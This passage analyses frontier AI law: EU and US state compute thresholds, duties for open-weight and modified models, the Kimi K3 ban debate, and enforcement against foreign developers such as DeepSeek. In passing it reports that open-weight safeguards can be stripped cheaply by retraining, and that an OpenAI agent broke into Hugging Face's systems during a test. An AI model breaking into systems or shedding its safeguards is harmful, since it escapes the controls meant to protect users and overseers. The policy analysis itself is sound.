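The EU can correct both kinds of error, because its threshold of 10^25 operations is only a presumption. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model that does so is a systemic-risk model even if its training took 8 × 10^24 operations. In practice, however, developers have to notify the Commission about a new model only when it passes the compute threshold, so the Commission has to identify models below the threshold itself.

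If it does, the Commission can designate the model, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider has the full set of duties from when the Commission informs it. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new and detailed reasons.

The scores above would make it easier to justify designating a model like K3 than GLM-5.2. To designate a model, the Commission must conclude that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. GLM-5.2's index score is almost nine points below Claude Fable 5's, which would be weak evidence of equal capability. A very large number of European users might support a case based on impact instead.

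In the other direction, a provider whose model is over the threshold can argue that it doesn't deserve the label. The European Commission makes this difficult:

- The provider must produce the evidence, such as benchmark results, and it must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.
- Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.
- It can't rely on its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model whose dangerous abilities are behind a filter still poses a systemic risk.
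- If it wins, its extra duties end, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

These objections should become easier to win as the frontier advances, because the Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. It will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. A provider with a mediocre model trained on 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a fair case in 2026 that it would not have had in 2023.

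It isn't clear whether the Commission has designated a model below the threshold or accepted a provider's objection. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to confidentiality, so a designation should eventually become public. A successful objection might be harder to spot, since the model would be missing from the list.

The state laws have no equivalent procedure. Attorneys general and state agencies cannot extend these laws to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it turns out to be. A developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations also cannot get an exemption by arguing that the model is harmless.

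### How many models pass each threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thought were probably below that level but couldn't rule out. The 33 came from 12 developers, including three Chinese companies, ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai. Grok-3 was the only model that Epoch confidently placed above the state threshold of 10^26. Epoch's central estimate for Claude Opus 4 was also above that threshold, but it was speculative.

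In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), researchers forecast how quickly the second number would grow. They projected the size of the largest training run each year, the number of notable models, and how compute would be spread among them:

| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
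| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 |

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the end of 2026, so we can't yet tell which scenario came closest. Spending figures cast doubt on the conservative one, which assumes that investment stalls once the data centres already under construction are finished. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold each year. At $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $110 million to $170 million. Anthropic's quarterly spending would cover dozens of such runs, although much of it presumably goes on serving customers and experiments.

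The largest training runs may now be far above both thresholds. In Epoch's median scenario, their compute grows 4.6-fold each year. If that rate had held since Grok-3, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use around 7 × 10^27 operations, about 70 times the state threshold and 700 times the EU one. By then, a threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models would also cover many ordinary ones.

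The number of developers matters more than the number of models in determining who is left out, because the state laws cover any developer with at least one model above 10^26. Thirty such models could come from six companies with five models each, or from 20 companies. Epoch's forecast also leaves out models that companies never announce.

### Who checks the figures

Both systems rely on developers to calculate their own compute. In the EU, a provider must estimate a model's compute before the main training run begins. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The notice must give the compute to two significant digits and explain how the provider estimated it. If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, but it first needs a reason to suspect that the provider's figure is wrong.

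The states receive even less information. No state law requires a developer to report its training compute, so a company that decides it is below the threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't have to tell anyone or explain how it calculated its compute.

Outsiders can check a model's training compute only roughly. When a developer publishes its parameter and token counts, anyone can estimate compute with the formula. When it doesn't, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so an outsider using it would have put the model on the wrong side of the EU threshold. If a model is near a threshold, such an estimate is enough reason to question the developer but not to accuse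 it.

### The case for a compute threshold

Despite these problems, compute has advantages over other measures. A developer can estimate it in advance, but can measure capability only once there is a model to test. Calculating compute also costs almost nothing, so a university group or small company can establish in minutes that it is nowhere near 10^25 operations, without paying for dangerous-capability tests to prove that the law doesn't apply to it. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, but chose it partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

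*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Newsom's expert panel, accepts that thresholds are necessary but advises policymakers to plan for changing both the threshold values and the measures they are based on. Proposals for doing that raise separate questions of cost.

The argument is strongest when the threshold is only a first filter. A simple test that wrongly includes some models and misses others is acceptable if somebody then looks more closely at the doubtful cases. EU law includes this second step, although the Commission still has to find the models that the filter misses. The states' only second step is a revenue test, which can't add a developer that the compute filter misses. K3 would be outside the state laws even if Moonshot were based in San Francisco, unless the model's compute was several times higher than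 the published figures suggest.

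## What changes when a developer publishes the model's weights?

Publishing a model's weights can free its developer from some EU duties, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. It doesn't seem to bring any exemption under the three state laws. It also ends most of the developer's control over how people use the model. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, and US officials spent the following months discussing how to discourage American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

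### The EU exemption for open models

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from three duties. They do not have to write technical documentation for regulators, or separate documentation for companies that build the model into products. Providers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint an authorised representative there.

Developers that publish a model's weights must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission keeps these two duties because weights reveal little about training data. Anyone can download a model without learning which books it was trained on or whether the developer respected publishers' objections.

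To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Its licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding but show how it intends to enforce the Act, are fairly strict about what counts:

| Licence term or business practice | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
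| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Modified versions must carry the same licence terms | Yes |
| Proportionate limits on uses that endanger public safety | Yes |
| Optional paid support or a premium version | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| An extra licence above a certain number of users | No |
| A separate commercial licence for particular uses | No |
| Access only through the provider's own paid or ad-funded site | No |

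K3 probably fails this test. Under Moonshot AI's licence, a company that sells access to language models, and that together with its affiliates has had revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 only required large commercial products to display the model's name, which the Commission would probably accept as a form of credit. He also notes that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

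The exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. K3's training compute is probably above 10^25 operations, so it would probably lose the exemption on this ground too.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains the exemption by arguing that holding developers to some duties is impractical once they have given up control of their weights, so the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. But that can't explain why the exemption ends for systemic-risk models, since a developer has no more control over a powerful open model than over a weak one. The Commission's explanation fits better. Publishing weights makes a model more transparent, so it can replace some of the paperwork meant to provide transparency, but it can't replace a safety evaluation.

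A small difference in training compute can therefore determine most of an open-weight developer's EU duties. If DeepSeek's V4-Pro is just below the 10^25 threshold and has a qualifying licence, DeepSeek needs only the copyright policy and the training summary. If the model is just above the threshold, DeepSeek has the full set of duties and needs a representative in the EU.

None of the three state laws appears to exempt open weights. California defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. A frontier developer that released its weights would have to publish the same transparency report as one that only sold access. Few developers have likely had to do this yet, because the leading open-weight models probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

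### From developer to host to product

Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, shows how duties change as weights pass between companies. Moonshot published the weights, hosts such as Hugging Face distribute Kimi models, and the US company Anysphere used K2.5 to build a model for its coding tool, Cursor.

Moonshot is the provider of K2.5 under EU law, because uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. If K2.5 took fewer than 10^25 operations to train and its licence was as permissive as K2's, Moonshot's only obligations are the copyright policy and the training summary. It has no obligations in California unless it has trained another model with more than 10^26 operations.

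The Commission treats whoever developed and uploaded the model as the provider, so Hugging Face, which stores the files, isn't the provider. A cloud company that runs K2.5 on its own servers and sells access under the original name probably isn't either, because it neither developed the model nor was the first to put it on the market. California's SB 53 also puts no duties on hosts.

Publishing a model's weights leaves a gap in incident reporting. A developer that sells access to a closed model can see misuse and must report serious incidents. With an open-weight model, a host may see the misuse, but the rules for model developers don't require the host to report anything.

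Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds an unmodified open model into a product is the provider of an AI system. Its duties depend on what the product does and are heaviest for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Teichmann notes that product makers rely on the model developer's documentation for their own risk assessments. The open-source exemption removes the developer's duty to supply that documentation, so the product maker has to work from whatever the developer chooses to publish and run its own tests. The product maker has no duties under SB 53.

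The product maker can also become the model's provider if it obtains a model outside the EU and sells the finished product inside the EU. The original developer normally remains the provider, but if it has clearly excluded the EU market, as Meta has done with some of its Llama models, the product maker takes over the provider's duties.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under EU law, somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses a fixed one instead:

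- about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, if the original is a systemic-risk model
- about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, if it isn't.

The modifier must document only its own changes and any new training data. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the EU presumes the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties.

The Commission expected few modifications to meet this test when it published the guidelines in July 2025. Anysphere seems to have met it easily less than a year later. News coverage quoted by Slashdot reports that Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes a March post by Cursor's Lee Robinson saying that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the final model's compute. Anysphere's own training therefore used about three times the base model's compute, which is nine times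 the Commission's guideline of one third.

Composer 2 may even be a systemic-risk model. K2 took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations to train. If K2.5 took at least as many, Composer 2 took at least 1.2 × 10^25 in total, including its base model's compute, which the EU also counts. That would put Composer 2 over the threshold even though its base was below it. It isn't clear whether Anysphere has notified the Commission.

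California's SB 53 would apply only if Composer 2 had used about eight times as much compute. Anysphere's revenue doesn't affect this threshold, although Digital Applied reports that Cursor's annualised revenue had already passed $1 billion in November 2025.

California's law also seems to have a loophole for modified models. The original training run counts towards whether a model is a frontier model, but a developer is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds 6 × 10^25 more. The finished model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but on a natural reading of the law neither company is a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would be the provider of a systemic-risk model.

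The EU's guideline has a different weakness, because a modification can be dangerous without using much compute. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China says anyone could strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) for a few thousand dollars in compute. At typical rental prices for chips, $5,000 buys around 4 × 10^21 operations. A third of the training compute of GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series, is more than 500 times that.

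The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. It would first have to find out who removed them. The House report notes that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and distribute it inside other products without disclosing where it came from.

### What the developer can no longer do

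The developer of a closed model can monitor customers, cut them off, filter questions and answers, and quickly replace the model. If it publishes the weights, it can still do all this on its own service, but not for anyone running a copy elsewhere. Those copies are still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove the refusals.

The EU's stricter duties are hard to meet once a model's weights are published. They apply throughout a systemic-risk model's life, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to take safety measures or recall a model from the market. Moonshot could obey a recall order by deleting K3 from its public page and ending its contracts with hosts, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already made. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) adds in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that a developer can't restrict a published model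 to certain regions either.

Most safety work on an open model therefore has to happen before release. A recital to the AI Act says that early notice to the Commission is especially important for planned open-source releases because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

Moonshot controlled access to K3 for 11 days, from launching it on its own platform on 16 July to publishing the weights on 27 July. During that time it could have monitored customers and withdrawn the model if it found a serious problem. Its licence also gives it some influence over large hosts, because it can refuse to sign an agreement with them. The public licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't require hosts to monitor misuse or report incidents to Moonshot, though the separate agreements with large hosts might.

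### Kimi K3 and the debate over a US ban

US officials were worried about Chinese AI companies before K3 came out. In June 2026, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

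K3's launch revived the argument within days. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported on 20 July that officials were again considering a ban, but that downloadable weights could make it nearly impossible to enforce. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying Axios's reporting, described milder options, including limits on government purchases and official cybersecurity warnings.

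Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then accused Moonshot of breaking US export controls. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his claim that the company had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

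Moonshot published the weights on schedule the following week. Willison found seven companies selling access to K3 that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most of them charged the same price as Moonshot.

It is harder to tell how many US companies run K3 themselves, because they can do so without a contract or payment. But some large companies depend on other Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

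The House committees make the case for restriction in their November report, comparing Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. US carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees fear that US companies will come to depend on Chinese models just as Chinese developers start to charge for them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

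The committees also argue that Chinese developers are giving away dangerous hacking abilities. They cite a US developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

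Opponents answered that a ban would hurt Americans without stopping anyone else from using the models. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary published the day after the weights came out, argues that US researchers would lose tools that their foreign rivals could still use, and that a ban could undo progress in AI safety talks with Beijing. It also points out that defenders use these models. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its response. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that in December the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access.

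The opponents' argument about hacking is more convincing. A US rule against the download won't stop a criminal who is willing to rob a bank, and the South Korean attacks happened outside US jurisdiction. The dependence argument for a restriction is stronger, because the companies that might become dependent are established US businesses that would obey it.

It is uncertain whether the US government could legally ban downloads. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who has suggested that courts might treat a downloaded model as information, which is exempt from some of the relevant controls. K3's licence, through which Moonshot is trying to earn money from the model, makes it harder for large hosts to rely on this exemption. A US cloud company that signs an agreement with Moonshot is plainly doing business with it, so the government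 could block the transaction or put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

Putting a developer on the Entity List might achieve much less. Zhipu is already on it, and its weights are still publicly available.

As of early December, the administration does not appear to have banned private companies from using K3 or any other Chinese open-weight model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the administration had not added any developer to the Entity List over distillation and was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans. Congress was advancing a bill to promote US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

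In November officials were considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb say on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters story reprinted as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) said it wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support. The rule would let customers know whose model they were dealing with, but neither it nor a ban would require Moonshot to publish a risk assessment.

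### What outsiders can check for themselves

Supporters of open weights can reply that critics don't need Moonshot's risk assessment, because they can test K3 themselves. This is a strong argument. Outsiders testing a closed model depend on the developer for access, and the developer can change the model between tests. With K3, they can keep a fixed copy, repeat each other's experiments, study the network's internal workings and test how easily the safeguards can be removed. Government testers have examined Chinese models too. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so running it requires expensive hardware, but researchers who only want to test its behaviour can pay a host for access.

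But outsiders can't tell from K3's weights which dangers Moonshot tested for, what it found, or how it decided to publish the model, including whether it considered a delay. Nor can they tell whether anything went wrong while Moonshot's staff were using K3 internally. They can try to repeat tests of what K3 can do, but only once the weights are public, when it is too late to keep a dangerous model from spreading. The House committees also warn that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave.

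There is little reliable evidence on how well open-weight developers comply with the EU's transparency duties. Outsiders can look for the training-content summary, which providers must publish, but providers give the technical documentation to the authorities only on request. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Moonshot hasn't disclosed which chips it used to train K3. That makes K3 harder for outsiders to assess, but it doesn't show that Moonshot has broken EU law.

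The Commission can now demand information and evaluate models, so Cerqueira Da Costa was too pessimistic in arguing in April that regulators would have to take providers' declarations on trust because they couldn't verify them. Open weights should make the evaluations easier, since the Commission can download the model without asking. But it can't use the weights alone to confirm a developer's training compute or data sources, which determine whether the exemption applies and whether the training summary is accurate.

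Incidents are even harder to check. If somebody used a copy of K3 to attack a hospital, the hospital might not know which model was involved, and Moonshot might never hear about the attack. If Moonshot did find out, it would probably have to report the attack to the Commission, but SB 53 wouldn't require Moonshot, the host or the hospital to tell California.

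## Can these laws reach a developer in another country?

Frontier AI laws can cover foreign developers, but regulators have little power to enforce them against one that has no staff, assets or paying customers in their territory. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since August 2026 and has sent questions to more than 30 companies, but it hasn't said whether any of them is Chinese. No US state appears to have used its frontier AI law against a foreign developer. These state laws may not cover any yet, because the leading Chinese models probably took less computation to train than the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations.

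The best evidence on what works with foreign developers comes from privacy law. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that EU law didn't apply to it, but by the end of April it had done nearly everything South Korea's regulator asked.

### Which foreign developers the laws cover

The European Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The same test applies to American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

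A developer could argue that it never entered the European market. DeepSeek made this argument in Italy under privacy law, and it failed because Italians could use DeepSeek's website. The argument would probably fail under the AI Act too, since the Commission treats a free upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market.

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a large enough model. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the Act isn't explicitly limited to developers based in California. The firm expects the state to apply the Act to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other laws. The Illinois definitions don't appear to contain a location test either.

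New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A single paying customer in Manhattan would probably be enough to meet that condition. Read literally, the act could even cover a developer that has never dealt with a New Yorker, because if somebody in Buffalo downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a local server, the model is operating in New York. But the US Constitution would probably stop the state from applying the act to such a developer.

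### What limits a US state

A state court needs power over the defendant before it can hear a case. Under *International Shoe*, a 1945 Supreme Court decision, a company based elsewhere must have enough contact with the state to make a lawsuit there fair. The case must also relate to those contacts.

In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker injured in New Jersey by a metal-cutting machine sued its British manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts couldn't hear the case because the manufacturer, which sold to the whole United States through a distributor, hadn't aimed its sales at New Jersey in particular. A developer that uploads weights for the whole world is in a similar position. It knows that people in every state will probably download them, but it hasn't chosen any state as a market.

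A foreign developer is probably easier to sue if it sells access directly to customers. In 2025 a federal appeals court, in *Briskin v. Shopify*, let a Californian sue the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify in California over data it had allegedly taken from his phone. The court rejected Shopify's defence that it treated California like everywhere else. A Chinese developer that knowingly takes payments from Californians would probably have to answer a suit about that service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 may also create contacts with the United States, because it requires large hosts, some of them American, to sign agreements with Moonshot.

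The second constitutional limit comes from Congress's power over commerce between the states and with foreign countries. Courts have inferred from this power that a state law may not discriminate against outside businesses, or burden trade far more than its local benefits justify.

This limit still lets a state set conditions for products sold within its borders, even if producers elsewhere have to change how they work. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The burden of the AI laws also looks modest, since a developer could probably meet much of its duty in all three states with one set of documents on its website.

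SB 53 is most vulnerable to legal challenge where a model has no connection with California. A company that trains a large model in Shenzhen and offers it only in China meets the Act's definition of a frontier developer, but a court would probably refuse to apply the Act to it. New York's location test avoids most of this problem. Courts are also more wary of state rules that affect foreign trade, because these can interfere with the federal government's dealings with other countries.

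Baker Botts expected that a growing number of state AI laws could lead to lawsuits over the burden they place on interstate commerce. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on that ground. A ruling against SB 53 would matter far more to US developers than to Chinese ones, because it could free US developers from a law that California can easily enforce against them.

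### Winning a case and collecting a fine

Suppose Alibaba and DeepSeek each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027, sell access to Californians, and publish none of the documents that SB 53 requires.

Alibaba has US offices and its shares trade in New York. Its revenue is far above $500 million, so the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. If the state won, it could try to collect the penalty from Alibaba's property in the United States. But Alibaba would probably comply long before that, because a lawsuit would cost it more in lost business than a transparency report would.

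DeepSeek would be much harder to pursue:

- The state would have to show that DeepSeek and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million, without published accounts to rely on.
- It would normally have to deliver the lawsuit through the Chinese government. The treaty on serving court papers abroad lets a country refuse a request that it thinks would infringe its sovereignty or security.
- If DeepSeek ignored the case and lost by default, the state would need to find its money in the United States, such as payments owed by American customers. Courts generally don't collect other countries' fines, so a Chinese court would be very unlikely to help.

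Winning could still help California somewhat, because a public judgment might discourage American companies from signing contracts with DeepSeek. But the judgment would do little about people who download the weights for free.

US states have acted against DeepSeek using powers other than frontier AI laws. In February 2025, Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation of DeepSeek under the state's privacy law and demanded documents about its app from Apple and Google. Both companies have large US operations, so Texas could compel them to respond even if DeepSeek didn't. It isn't clear what came of the investigation.

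Other states have restricted DeepSeek on government devices or networks. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes such restrictions in ten states, including Virginia, New York and Texas. A state can do this without a court's help because it controls its own computers. But these restrictions don't require DeepSeek to publish or fix anything, and they don't apply to private users.

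### What the EU can do to a foreign developer

Article 54 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative must check that the developer has met its duties, keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission can write to the representative instead of the developer. A representative that has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

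The copy of the documentation is probably the most useful part of this arrangement. For a systemic-risk model, it includes the developer's evaluation results. If a Chinese developer stopped answering, the Commission could still ask the developer's representative in, say, Vienna for the copy. But the representative doesn't usually hold the developer's money and can't change the model.

The open-source exemption weakens the requirement to appoint a representative in the EU. If DeepSeek's V4-Pro qualifies for the exemption, the Commission may have nobody in the EU to contact about the model. Moonshot's K3 is unlikely to qualify, so Moonshot probably does need a representative.

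Friedl (2025), a lawyer writing for the firm Taylor Wessing, argues that authorities should restrict or prohibit a model if its provider persistently fails to appoint a representative. Friedl adds that representatives also risk fines. But the penalty clause Friedl cites deals with representatives for high-risk AI systems, so it may not apply to representatives for general-purpose models.

Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, sets out the Commission's other main powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Each has a different weakness when the developer is abroad:

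| Power | What the Commission can do | Main weakness against a distant developer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Only the developer may know whether the answers are true |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | Test a model and demand access to it | A developer can withhold a closed model, though anyone can test open weights |
| Orders (Article 93) | Require safety measures, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Copies of open weights stay in circulation |
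| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Collection depends on finding assets in the EU |

The Commission can enforce its fines through the courts of EU countries, but those courts can only seize property they can reach. They can still reach a Chinese developer that has a big business in Europe. ByteDance, for example, has a lot of property there. Its subsidiary TikTok has its European headquarters in Dublin, and in May 2025 Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million for sending Europeans' data to China.

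These powers mainly target the model's provider. To reach copies held by other companies, European authorities would have to persuade or compel app stores and hosts to act, and the one serious attempt to do this with DeepSeek failed.

### Italy's block on DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day. It claimed that it hadn't entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that EU privacy law didn't apply to it.

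Staff at the Garante found that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked for people who already had accounts. In a press release of 30 January, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025), the Garante called DeepSeek's reply wholly insufficient. The same day, it barred DeepSeek's two operating companies from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists several violations, including DeepSeek's failure to appoint the EU representative that privacy law requires.

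The order's effect depended on how people got access to the model:

- **DeepSeek's app:** New users could no longer get it from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had removed it before the order.
- **DeepSeek's website:** The order made it illegal for DeepSeek to go on serving people in Italy, although the site was still working for existing users that day.
- **Another company's servers:** The order named only the two DeepSeek companies, so it didn't stop a cloud company from running the model and selling access.
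- **Downloaded weights:** The order didn't cover them. An Italian company could download R1 and run it on its own computers.

CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an analysis from early 2025, had expected broader privacy restrictions. It said they would presumably apply no matter who provided access to the model, and would probably affect Microsoft, which had begun offering it on its Azure cloud.

Leaving downloaded copies alone made sense for a privacy regulator. Someone who runs R1 on a computer in Milan doesn't send their conversations to China, so the Garante's main concern doesn't apply. Exempting those copies would make much less sense for a regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because a downloaded copy can help an attacker at least as much as the website can, and DeepSeek can't monitor how it's used.

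Italy's block was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj. Worldwide downloads of DeepSeek models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, so regulators didn't stop DeepSeek's growth. But that figure is little help in judging the Italian order, because it covers the whole world and starts from a time when few people had heard of the company. Christakis and Raj also found that DeepSeek's share of users stayed low in Europe and North America. They attribute this partly to regulation, which is plausible, but people there also had plenty of other chatbots to choose from.

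German regulators tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its app from German stores or bring its data handling into line with EU law. When DeepSeek didn't comply, the commissioner formally notified Apple and Google in June that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The notices didn't oblige the two companies to remove the app, and it was still available in Germany in January 2026.

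A binding order to an app store or a large host could have achieved more. It would have stopped casual users, and it would have affected companies with far more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek does. Determined users could still have gotten the weights from a site abroad or from each other.

### When DeepSeek did cooperate

DeepSeek responded quite differently to another Italian regulator. In June 2025 the country's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, opened a case about whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek filed a draft plan on 12 September and attended a hearing four days later, according to the AGCM's record of the company's commitments. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported in January that the authority had made the commitments binding and closed the case. DeepSeek promised to display permanent warnings in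 Italian below the chat window (AGCM, 2026) and to invest in reducing the errors.

A company that had told the Garante it wasn't in the Italian market now promised to warn Italian users in their own language. The request was also cheap to meet, since adding a sentence below a chat window costs much less than changing where a company stores its data or how it trains its models.

Greece got a quick result with a similarly simple demand. On 21 May 2025 its privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and within a week DeepSeek had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. Regulators in other countries had been complaining since January that DeepSeek had no representative. Luxembourg's regulator had warned that this made it "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights.

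South Korea's privacy regulator got the most. It sent DeepSeek an inquiry on 31 January 2025, and DeepSeek admitted that it had failed to consider Korean law when it launched. Over the next three months DeepSeek:

- suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February
- appointed a local representative by the end of that month
- let users keep their conversations out of its training data from 17 March
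- stopped sending their prompts to a ByteDance-owned company on 10 April
- accepted the regulator's remaining recommendations and restored the app on 28 April.

Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons for the difference. The Korean regulator had a record of tough enforcement, including ordering a company to destroy AI models built with unlawfully obtained data. South Korea may have been a more valuable market to DeepSeek than any single European country. And Korean law has a stricter rule on representatives.

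Under the Korean rule, a foreign company that has a business unit in South Korea must appoint that unit as its representative, whereas EU law lets a company hire an outside firm. A local unit usually has staff, assets and some influence over its parent, while a hired firm may have little more than an address and a contract. The Korean rule therefore gives a regulator more leverage over a company such as Google or Alibaba.

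But the rule is a poor explanation of what DeepSeek did. South Korea strengthened it in April 2025, about two months after DeepSeek appointed its representative, and the new version applies only to companies that already have a Korean unit. DeepSeek had no registered representative in the country when the regulator first contacted it. The regulator's reputation and the value of the market are better explanations, though nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much each mattered.

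South Korea has since extended the idea to AI law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative. The maximum fine for not doing so is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Developers that want Korean customers will probably comply, but the fine gives others little reason to.

All of these cases involved an online service that DeepSeek controlled and wanted people to use. The frontier AI laws also apply to a developer that only publishes weights, and such a developer has much less to lose from a regulator's threat to close a market.

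### EU enforcement since August 2026

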